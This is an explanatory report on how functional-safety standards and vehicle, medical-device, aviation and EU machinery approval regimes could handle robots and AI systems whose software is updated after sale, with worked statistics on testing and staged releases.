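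This is a particular problem for general-purpose robots, whose makers want to add tasks after the sale. An update that teaches a kitchen robot to chop vegetables can leave its speed, force and distance limits unchanged. But the maker would still have to show that the old limits are enough for the new task, or add new ones and have them assessed.

ISO 10218-1 does not cover some of these cases. It excludes home robots, medical robots and equipment for lifting people, as Hartmann and colleagues note. The standard therefore mainly covers factory arms, which are the easiest case for a fixed layer.

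### Robots that have to keep their balance

In Simplex, the safety unit is optional for machines that fail safely by themselves. Most robot arms come close to this because brakes can hold them when the power is off. The pendulum in the demonstration falls if nothing controls it, but engineers know how to write a simple, reliable program that keeps it upright. A walking robot also falls without control, but its balancing program is often a learned policy.

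In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 feasibility study, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens examined how much of a humanoid's safety stop engineers can certify today. They had a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid pick up a one-inch cube, carry it along a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor partly enclosed the workspace, which measured about 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

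If someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, an industrial safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link, using a safety protocol that detects lost or late messages. A software controller on the robot's computer received the command and signaled the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot could move again only after an operator confirmed it was safe. None of these steps cut the power, because the robot would have fallen over without it.

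The steps took the following times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Command reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a time-out of up to 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives and handles it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. They seem to have used the measured wireless delay, because the full 192 milliseconds would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances are longer than the short side of the workspace, and the robot may be walking towards the person at the same time.

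The last two steps take up about nine-tenths of the 1.1 seconds, and nobody can yet certify them. For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop in which two contactors cut the power with a PFH of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ under ISO 13849-1, or about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours. The figure is 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ under IEC 62061, which the example applies with a more cautious allowance for common-cause failures. The complete stop, including the button and the safety controller, has a PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ under ISO 13849-1 and therefore reaches PL e.

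These figures apply to the ordinary machine, not the humanoid. Where that machine has contactors, the G1 has a balancing policy, with no PFH, diagnostic coverage or estimate of common-cause failures. The robot's onboard computer is an ordinary commercial one, so the program that receives the stop command cannot be assigned a safety level either. Ding and colleagues could not determine which of the standard stop categories the robot performs.

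Stopping a humanoid can itself be dangerous. If the robot brakes too hard, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The policy must then keep working for as long as the robot stands, whereas a powered-down arm with its brakes on needs no software to stay in place.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. However, 12 trials without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 22 percent. The researchers did not measure stopping distance at different speeds or how often the system stops for no reason, and left both to a later study.

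For a robot like this, the balancing policy is part of the safety function. If the maker retrains it every month, the stopping time may change each time, and so may the distance at which the light curtain must stand. The maker could freeze the balancing policy and update only the software that chooses tasks. This helps, but a new task may still involve heavier loads or longer reaches that the frozen policy never had to balance. The maker could also rely on physical measures, such as keeping people further away than the robot can fall. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the walking speed to a range from which the robot can recover, and treating a fault in the balancing policy as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

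ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, open for consultation among the committee's members. At least two more steps follow. The next draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026). Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028.

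Europe plans to adopt the same text. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the European version as a project approved in January 2026 and connects it to the Machinery Regulation.

The draft excludes dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, and robots outside industrial workplaces. A separate Part 2 will deal with integration, so Part 1 alone will not cover how a factory should set up a humanoid next to its workers.

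### NVIDIA's Halos

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a version of the fixed-layer idea under the name Halos. Its robot computer, IGX Thor, runs AI models on the main processors and safety software on a separate part of the same chip, the "functional safety island". According to NVIDIA's product brief of February 2026, the island has its own processors, memory, power supply and clocks. A second safety processor is on the circuit board, outside the chip.

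This design addresses Sha's requirements for protection and timeliness fairly directly, because a larger AI model can't slow down a processor it doesn't run on. It might also supply the safety-rated computer that Ding and colleagues' humanoid lacked, though such a computer does not make a balancing policy certifiable. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building IGX Thor and Halos into its system for detecting people.

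The brief describes NVIDIA's development process as "compliant" with ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, but only "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. For random hardware failures, it lists the main chip as compatible up to SIL 2 and the island up to SIL 3. "Compatible" presumably means that a customer could use the chip in a system that reaches that level, which is a weaker claim than a certificate for the chip itself.

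NVIDIA's marketing is bolder. *Robotics Safety* calls the Halos operating system "safety-certified", but for the hardware it refers readers to third-party documents for what has been assessed and in which configuration. The core software is still in early access. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was inspecting the computer and operating system for "certification readiness", according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*. NVIDIA also cites 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety and more than 22,000 safety monitors. These figures measure effort and don't show how often robots with Halos fail.

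NVIDIA's own inspection lab checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. The lab is accredited, but a separate certification agency makes the final decision. This arrangement could save robot makers a lot of repeated work, but NVIDIA benefits when products built on its chips pass inspection. The agency should therefore examine the underlying evidence as well as the lab's certificate.

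One of NVIDIA's main examples crosses the boundary that the fixed layer is supposed to protect. Driverless forklifts often slow down or stop inside a trailer because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, AI software uses warehouse cameras to detect people in the loading area. If it detects none while the forklift is inside the trailer, a program on the safety island switches off the forklift's own protective system. The program switches the system back on as soon as a worker enters the area.

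TÜV Rheinland has inspected this as a safety concept, and NVIDIA has planned for some of the obvious failures. A second program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and restores the forklift's protection if it finds a problem. It is harder to guard against the network overlooking a worker in a clear image. Both programs may miss the error, and the safety island would then correctly carry out a decision based on false information.

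The pressure to do this is understandable, since cautious safety functions slow the work. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose thermal cameras that tell people from vehicles, so that a robot can let a vehicle come closer. But clothing hides some of a person's heat, which would matter for workers in thick jackets in a cold store. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses learned software to locate people and then sets the robot to the highest speed allowed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) records where workers stand and proposes new safety settings to suit. An integrator can review such a proposal before accepting it, but nobody at the site would review one that arrived in an automatic update.

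Under TR 5469, a network that decides when to switch off a protective system is part of the safety function (level A), even if it runs on a different processor. Retraining the network can change the conditions under which the forklift is protected, so each new version needs the long record of safe operation that a fixed layer was meant to make unnecessary.

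## How do cars and medical devices get approval for software that changes?

Carmakers and medical device makers also change their software after the sale, and regulators handle this in two main ways. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority audits how a carmaker handles updates, and looks at an individual update only if it affects an existing approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a plan for changing it. Both arrangements let a maker send out many updates without asking permission for each one, but rely on the maker to recognise which updates do need permission.

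### The audit and the identification number

UN vehicle regulations work through type approval. An authority has a sample of a new model tested, and the maker may then sell any number of vehicles built to the same design. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, extends this system to software updates. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 parties to the regulation.

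The approval authority first checks that the carmaker has a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, sending and recording updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that this is very different from a conventional vehicle regulation because assessors study the management system and interview people. The authority also tests a vehicle to see whether the documented measures exist in practice.

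If the company passes, it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority may check the company at any time and withdraw the certificate if it no longer meets the requirements. A carmaker without a certificate cannot get approval for a new model, but its existing approvals remain in force if the certificate expires.

For each update, the carmaker then has to follow its own audited procedures:

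1. Identify the target vehicles and check that their last known hardware and software are compatible with the update.
2. Find out which other systems depend on the one being changed.
3. Judge whether the update affects an approved system, for example by adding a function or by making old test results inapplicable.
4. Judge whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation, approved or not.
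5. Record the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether the maker asked for approval, and that the update passed its tests.

If a software change affects a vehicle's approval, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority. UN regulations typically let the authority either decide that the vehicle still complies or require a new test report before extending the approval.

A car's RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, identifies the software that matters for approval under a particular UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation No. 79, on steering. One number can cover programs on several of the car's computers. The maker keeps a register that links it to the exact software versions and their checksums, and an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

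An RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If a carmaker corrects a small steering fault and decides that the approval is unaffected, the number stays the same. The number therefore identifies what the authority approved, and an inspector who wants to know exactly which program is running has to check the software versions it covers.

The third step is to check whether old test results still cover the vehicle. This is a better test than the EU's for a substantial modification of a machine, because it doesn't depend on whether somebody must add a guard. But the maker decides whether the results still apply, and an authority may learn of a wrong decision only at an audit or after an accident. The decision is also hard for a retrained network, because the car may behave as before on the test track but differently on the road.

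### Installing an update safely

The most specific rules in Regulation No. 156 cover installation. An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or enter a safe state, which the Regulation defines as an operating mode without unreasonable risk.

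Some updates need a trained person, for example to recalibrate a sensor afterwards, and may go ahead only if someone with the right skill is present or in control of the process. A similar rule would help when an update makes a robot arm faster and its light curtain has to stand further away. The robot would keep its old speed until an integrator had moved the curtain.

The maker must also be able to tell the user before an update what it is for, which functions it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded. Machinery law gives employers no comparable right to information about robot updates.

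These rules deal with updates that go wrong during installation. A new pedestrian detector that installs correctly but fails to detect children counts as a successful update. The Regulation's technical specifications also do not require makers to try an update on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

Carmakers can get more detailed help from ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on software update engineering for road vehicles. It covers the organisation, the update project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest applicable standard, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal to map the Regulation's requirements to the standard in the UN's official interpretation document. That document is guidance, so a company that follows ISO 24089 still has to pass the audit. The standard also contains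 little on how well the updated function must perform. It helps a carmaker deliver the right file to the right car, which would also be useful to a robot maker with 10,000 machines in different states of repair.

### The 2026 amendments and the arguments over RXSWIN

The current disputes are mostly about bookkeeping, but they matter to anyone who has to find out what software a car is running. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026) records that the 01 series of amendments, which revises the rules on the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), became binding on 4 June 2026.

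It soon became unclear which approvals need a number. Under one interpretation, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, each regulation a maker assesses when it updates cars already on the road needs its own number, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. The same paper proposes that makers should no longer have to send the authority a new declaration each time a software version changes.

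A larger proposal would add software identification to 13 UN regulations, on subjects from brakes to lane keeping. Carmakers, like robot makers, may change a model's hardware or face stricter rules while it is still in production, so new cars and older ones need different software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would let carmakers obtain separate approvals for the two groups and avoid repeating tests where possible. An approval could also remain open for software updates to existing cars after production of the model ends, an option with no equivalent in machinery law.

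The carmakers' international organisation, OICA, doubts that putting RXSWIN clauses into every regulation adds much. At a meeting in February 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), it warned that this could create circular references between the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes an attempt to narrow the plan by removing a requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver-assistance systems comply with the 01 series. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles passed the amended proposal on to its next session, in January 2027.

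Germany raised a different problem in March 2026. One authority had issued a carmaker's update certificate and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany wanted a single authority to issue the certificate and approve the vehicle. Britain replied that a management system covers a whole company, so the change would have serious consequences for carmakers that use several authorities. It added that general quality-management certificates carry no such restriction. Two months later, both countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

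Germany's worry seems justified. The auditor knows how the company decides whether an update matters, and the approval authority knows what the car had to do to pass. Someone needs to know both to catch a wrong decision.

### The regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for two texts that set its first worldwide rules on automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that countries write into their own law. AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company, explains in its article *The UN GTR for ADS* that countries can apply this template through national approval or through certification by the maker.

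In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

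Under the UN rules, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The maker has to show this with a safety case rather than a single test. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities also audit the maker's safety management, and the maker has to monitor its vehicles after the sale, report on their performance and equip them to store safety-relevant data.

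A safety case comes closer than a one-time examination to what a robot fleet needs, because it can be revised when the software changes and monitoring can show whether its assumptions were right. But the authority has to use more judgement, because it must evaluate an argument instead of measuring a braking distance.

Monitoring requires a measure other than crash counts. In October 2026, the European Commission presented one candidate, which uses the distance to the vehicle ahead. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. That is good enough to compare two software versions over many miles, but as an alarm for single events it would probably be wrong very often, because nearly all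 driving is normal.

A UN group is also drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft treats a retrained system as a new version, which the maker must validate, verify and assess again before sending it out under Regulation No. 156. Regulated safety systems do not learn on the road. Because any retrained network gets the same treatment, the draft avoids the dispute in machinery law over whether a network that engineers retrain is "self-evolving".

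Repeating the assessment every month would be expensive, so the Netherlands suggested an alternative in October 2026. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and monitoring, and would then not need to reapprove each updated model. Japan is more worried about systems in which one network handles everything from perception to steering, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both countries' papers. The Dutch proposal would reduce checks on updated models, while Japan's concern is a reason for more scrutiny, and the working groups have not settled either issue.

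### Approving the changes in advance

American medical-device law starts from a rule much like the carmakers' third step. The maker of an authorised device must file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker initially decides whether a change meets that test. This works for a catheter that gets a new coating every few years, but a company that retrains a neural network every month would have a submission under review most of the time.

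In December 2022, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Draft guidance from August 2024 covers plans for medical devices in general.

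A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change in enough detail to test it. It also states whether the change happens automatically, and whether every device gets the same version or some adapt to their own site. The second part, the protocol, sets out which data the maker will collect, how it will retrain the model, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on each other. If a version fails its tests, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

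A powered wheelchair, for example, is a medical device in the United States. If it used a camera and a neural network to stop before obstacles, the plan might allow the maker to retrain the network with more pictures from the same camera. Each new version would have to detect all 3,000 obstacles in a test set that was not used for training. By the zero-failure bound, a version that passes has a miss rate below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

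Such a limit offers less protection if the maker can keep testing new versions. A version with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If engineers produce 14 versions of that quality, test each on fresh pictures and release whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Reusing the same pictures creates a different problem, because the engineers gradually adapt the network to them. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts as well as the number of misses.

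The unit in which a test counts errors also matters. Most of the AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology, where a program typically analyses one scan and a doctor looks at the result. The wheelchair might meet 100 obstacles an hour. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, it would miss one every ten hours, unless the network detected the obstacle in a later picture. A robot maker who borrowed this method would have to convert errors per picture into dangerous movements per hour, and the conversion depends on the site.

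### What falls outside a plan

The maker cannot use a plan to change the device's intended use. If the wheelchair is meant for flat indoor floors, the plan can't allow it to drive beside open stairs, however good the new network is. The plan also doesn't cover an urgent correction that nobody anticipated, or a different type of sensor unless it provides for one. For these changes the ordinary rule applies, and the maker has to judge whether a new submission is needed. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

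Many American medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. By law, a competitor may compare its product only with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with one changed later under a plan. This is sensible because the FDA has not examined the later version.

The FDA accepted plans for future software changes before Congress gave them a legal basis. In February 2020 it authorised software with such a plan that guides people through taking ultrasound pictures of the heart. The agency now states in its clearance letters when a plan is part of the decision, so researchers can count plans, but a count would reveal little about how well they work. A maker that follows its plan does not have to submit the changes, so the letters do not show how many updates it released, how many versions failed their tests, or whether patients were better off.

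### No approval at all, or approval for nearly everything

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The law requires no audit or plan, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale or updates afterward, although a maker may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires. If the maker or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the maker must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge through a recall.

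In the United States, a carmaker that discovers a dangerous fault in the morning can send out a correction in the afternoon, while a European carmaker may have to wait for an authority if the correction affects an approval. The disadvantage of the American system is that the first independent review of a new version may come after people have been hurt. NHTSA can also act only on what it learns from owners' complaints, crash reports and the companies' own data.

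The United States supported the global text on automated driving but does not require safety cases. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and monitoring after the sale. The comment period runs until July 2027.

Aviation is the strictest of the four systems. Under American rules, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. Minor changes also need approval, but by a simpler method. To classify a software change, engineers do a change impact analysis, much as they would for a machine's safety software. Among other things, they check whether the change alters the flow of data, uses up spare memory or processing time, or weakens the separation between critical and less critical software. They then repeat any verification the change affects.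 The work is heaviest for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Approval depends on what the maker tells the authority. Late in development, Boeing gave MCAS, a flight-control function of the 737 MAX, more power over the aircraft's tail. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key certification engineers at the aviation regulator had not known about the change to MCAS.

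### A retrained obstacle detector

The approval systems are easiest to compare if the same update goes through all of them. Suppose a maker retrains an obstacle detector because it makes machines stop too often for shadows. The new version halves the number of unnecessary stops, but it overlooks people in dark clothing in two out of 1,000 encounters instead of one, and the maker has not noticed.

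| System | Before release | Who else has to agree | If the detector proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle rules | Maker judges whether the update affects an approval | The authority, if it does | Authority can demand action on the type |
| FDA plan | Maker runs the tests in the plan | Nobody, if the version passes | Maker reports injuries and corrects or recalls |
| US vehicle law | Maker decides on its own tests | Nobody | Maker recalls the vehicles |
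| Aviation | Maker analyses the impact and repeats verification | The aviation authority, directly or through a method it has accepted | Authority can ground the aircraft |

In a car, the detector might be part of the automatic emergency brake, which has its own UN regulation. A conscientious maker would conclude that the old test results no longer cover the vehicle and ask for an extension of the approval. The authority might then repeat the track tests, which the new version would almost certainly pass. But engineers need about 18,500 encounters with each version to detect a rise from one to two misses in 1,000 with reasonable certainty, and no authority runs that many tests. The tests for re-approval would confirm that the brake works without revealing such a change. A good audit could still help if the auditors had asked how the company checks whether the network has become worse at recognising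 some groups of people.

The wheelchair maker is more likely to catch the problem, but only if its plan lists people in dark clothing as a group to test. The plan could require that the new version do no worse than the old one on any listed group. Engineers can run both versions on the same stored pictures, which takes hours and makes small differences easier to see. If the plan sets only an overall limit, the new version could do worse on people in dark clothing and still pass because it has improved on everything else.

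Under American vehicle law, the maker releases the update when it is satisfied with it. Whether anyone finds the fault depends on how many cars have it and how good the maker's monitoring is. In aviation, engineers would face a problem much earlier, because an impact analysis can't narrow down what retraining has changed. They would have to verify the whole detector again, assuming they had found a way to get a learned detector approved for a critical function at all.

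So none of these procedures would reliably catch the mistake. The FDA's comes closest because the company must write down what would count as a worse detector before it has a new version it wants to release.

### What robots lack

Robot makers could quickly adopt some parts of these approval systems, such as the installation rules in Regulation No. 156. A fixed identification number for safety-relevant software would also be as useful in a warehouse as at a roadside inspection. The other parts depend on institutions that don't exist for robots.

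A carmaker knows which authority granted its approval, and a device maker in the United States deals with the FDA. Most robot makers declare conformity themselves, so they have no approval to extend and no authority to which they could submit a plan for changes. Responsibility is also split between the arm's maker and the integrator. Vehicle regulators are starting to face a similar split, because a technology company may supply the same driving system to several carmakers. A British paper from October 2026 considers approving such a system separately, which would avoid repeated assessments. The paper also describes likely problems with dividing the requirements, suppliers withholding information, and unclear legal responsibility. A robot integrator would face the same problems when an arm's maker sends an update without explaining it.

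Vehicle law may come to cover some robots. UN expert groups concluded in 2026 that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Such a category would not cover robot arms fixed to a factory floor.

Every car has an identification number and a registered keeper, so a maker or an authority can find the cars with a faulty software version even after several changes of owner. Robots have serial numbers, but no public register connects them to a site. The maker's server lists the robots that are online, but it may not include one that a customer has disconnected or sold to a workshop in another country. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because a maker needs most of the same information to send updates.

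American device makers must generally tell the FDA within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, so the agency does not depend on the company alone. For robots in the US, the duty falls on employers, who must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Those reports concern the injured worker and need not mention the software version, and employers need not report an arm that misses someone by a centimetre. In the EU, the robot's maker must report dangerous products, but the broader incident reporting planned for some AI systems has not yet begun.

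**A narrow intended use** may be the hardest condition for robots to meet. The FDA can approve changes in advance because it knows what the device is for, so it can ask whether a new version does the same job as well as the old one. Driving is a much broader task, but it takes place on roads with common rules, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. A household robot that carries laundry this month and chops vegetables the next has neither common rules nor a standard of comparison. Its maker could define the intended use task by task, with separate tests and limits for each, and treat any new task as outside the approved plan. The robot would then be less general than advertised, but an update that let it use a knife would need a new assessment, which it may not need under the present EU test.

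## Could the release process be certified instead of each version?

If an outside body had to examine every monthly update, a robot maker would need twelve approvals a year. The outside body could instead approve the way the maker develops, tests and releases its software, and leave each release to the maker. Vehicle authorities already audit carmakers in this way under UN Regulation No. 156, and the FDA can approve a plan for changes to a medical device. A procedure in EU machinery law could do something similar for a few robot components.

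### What a notified body can already approve

The procedure is full quality assurance, or module H, in Annex IX of the European Union's Machinery Regulation. *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which applies until January 2027, has an older version. The manufacturer documents how it designs, checks and tests its products, then applies to a notified body of its choice. At least one auditor must have experience with the technology. The auditors visit the company and read the technical documentation for one model in each category to check that the company can identify the legal requirements that apply and carry out the right tests. After approving the system, the notified body returns for periodic audits and may also visit unannounced and test products.

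Under type-examination, the maker of a people-detecting network may have to get a new version approved. Under module H, the maker has to tell the notified body about intended changes to its quality system, so it could apparently retrain the network every month without seeking approval. But if its approved procedures required 10,000 test images and it wanted to use 5,000, the notified body would have to decide whether the quality system was still adequate.

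Most robot software can't be certified this way, because Article 25 allows module H only for products on the Regulation's list. A company can hire auditors to examine how it releases a grasping policy, but their approval has no standing under the Regulation. Even if a robot contains a learned safety function that falls under Part A of that list, the compulsory assessment covers only that function.

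Annex IX also deals mainly with products before they are sold. It covers design, manufacture and final inspection, and does not mention staged releases, rollback or updates to machines in use. The manufacturer must describe the tests it carries out "before, during and after manufacture", but notified bodies might disagree about whether this includes tests of updates. If the notified body finds that a product no longer complies, it must demand a correction and, if necessary, suspend or withdraw its approval. Withdrawal would stop the manufacturer from certifying new products this way, but it would not remove a bad version from robots that already have it.

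### Safety cases that change with the software

Auditors can confirm that a maker follows its procedures, but those procedures may not be enough to keep people safe. A safety case is meant to address this by setting out a structured argument that the product is safe, and the UN's rules on automated driving require one. The best-known standard for writing a safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in April 2020 for driverless vehicles.

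Under UL 4600, an assessor judges the quality of a company's argument that its product is safe. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a test. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, an engineer who led its development, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Its scope, as quoted in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 and still sell a vehicle that most people would consider too dangerous.

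The standard also covers some machines other than cars, including vehicles for mining, agriculture and maintenance. UL's *Intent and key principles* says later standards are expected to adapt it to particular products. Robot arms would need such an adaptation.

The safety performance indicator is the most useful part for a fleet that gets monthly updates. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines it as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to revise the argument. Cornering smoothness is normally not an indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

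Suppose the safety case for a palletising arm includes the claim that the arm always stops within 0.5 seconds, because integrators relied on that figure when they placed their light curtains. The robot can time every stop and report any that take longer. If each robot makes 20 protective stops a day, 100 robots supply 2,000 measurements a day without anyone having to get hurt. An update that makes the arm slower to stop would probably show up on the first day.

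A company can check some safety claims only against the record of its whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not refute it, because that incident may be the one allowed or the start of a trend.

Indicators need data, which are easier to collect in a warehouse than in a home. Gao and colleagues want incident reports, near misses and interventions by safety systems to feed back into the original hazard analysis. They also want data collection to stay in proportion to its safety purpose, particularly in private places. Footage of every close pass in a bathroom would be useful evidence, but few people would buy a household robot that recorded it.

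Several groups want the whole safety case to change along with the system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets the strictest condition, that the safety argument for an automated vehicle must stay valid the whole time the vehicle is in service. Revisions to the argument are based mainly on field evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that connects mathematical proofs from the design stage with monitoring during operation and with later updates.

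This is a lot of work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a safety case that may contain more than 150 smaller cases, with engineers analysing how each update affects safety. Software can draw the diagrams from the framework's spreadsheet templates. But if a retrained policy could affect all 150 cases, engineers would have to review about seven every working day to finish before the next monthly update. They would probably start approving them without much thought. A maker could reduce the work by basing most claims on a fixed safety layer, so that a new policy affects only a few of them.

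### A staged release on the example fleet

A staged release puts the new version on a few robots first, and on more only if no problem appears. Engineers call the first step a canary release. Suppose the maker of the 10,000 warehouse robots sends an update to 100 of them, to 1,000 after a week, and to all of them after another week.

At 10 hours a day, 100 robots run 100 × 10 × 7 = 7,000 hours in a week. If the new version makes a dangerous movement at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). For a fault at 10⁻⁴ per hour, λT is 0.7 and the chance is 50 percent. The table gives the chance for three groups and three rates:

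| Robots with the new version for a week | Hours | Fault at 10⁻⁴ per hour | Fault at 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fault at 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,000 | 50% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 700,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

The two early stages will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, provided someone recognises the movement as dangerous. They will probably miss one that occurs once in a million hours.

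Staging also limits the harm while the maker works out what is wrong. If a fault at 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30 days to correct, a group of 100 robots makes about three dangerous movements in that time, while the whole fleet would make 300. This only works if the maker doesn't move to the next stage while it is investigating.

The robots still waiting for the update also serve as a comparison group, because they run the old version in the same season and with the same packaging. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions in every scenario on success, unsafe actions, delays, human interventions and energy use. Even the first stage provides enough data to detect changes in common events. At ten seconds per pick, its 100 robots make about 2.5 million picks in a week, so a doubling of the drop rate for cardboard boxes would be obvious within minutes. Unexplained stops are much rarer.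 The old version causes about seven a week in a group this size, so a doubling to 14 would suggest a problem but could still be chance.

Urgent fixes fit badly into this schedule because two weeks of staging leave a known security hole open on most of the fleet. A maker needs a faster route for these fixes, and an auditor should check how often the maker uses it for updates that could have waited.

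### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to halt the release at the first dangerous movement, but this can make the process useless if the old version also makes such movements. Suppose the old version makes one every 100,000 hours, which the maker accepts because the safety stop protects people. In a week with 1,000 robots, an equally good new version would make 0.7 such movements on average. The rule would therefore halt half of all harmless updates, and engineers would soon learn to explain away the first event.

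If the maker halts at the third event instead, it stops only about 3 percent of the harmless updates in that week, but still stops 97 percent of versions that are ten times as dangerous as the old one. However, a bad version then makes two additional dangerous movements before anyone acts, so an injury should halt the release at once, whatever the count.

The maker should fix the rule before the release, as Yang and colleagues recommend, and have the system return to the old version automatically when the data cross the threshold. Otherwise, a manager who sees a third event the day before a large customer's deadline will be tempted to find a reason not to count it. The rule also needs a minimum number of working hours, because a week without accidents is not evidence of safety if the robot stood idle.

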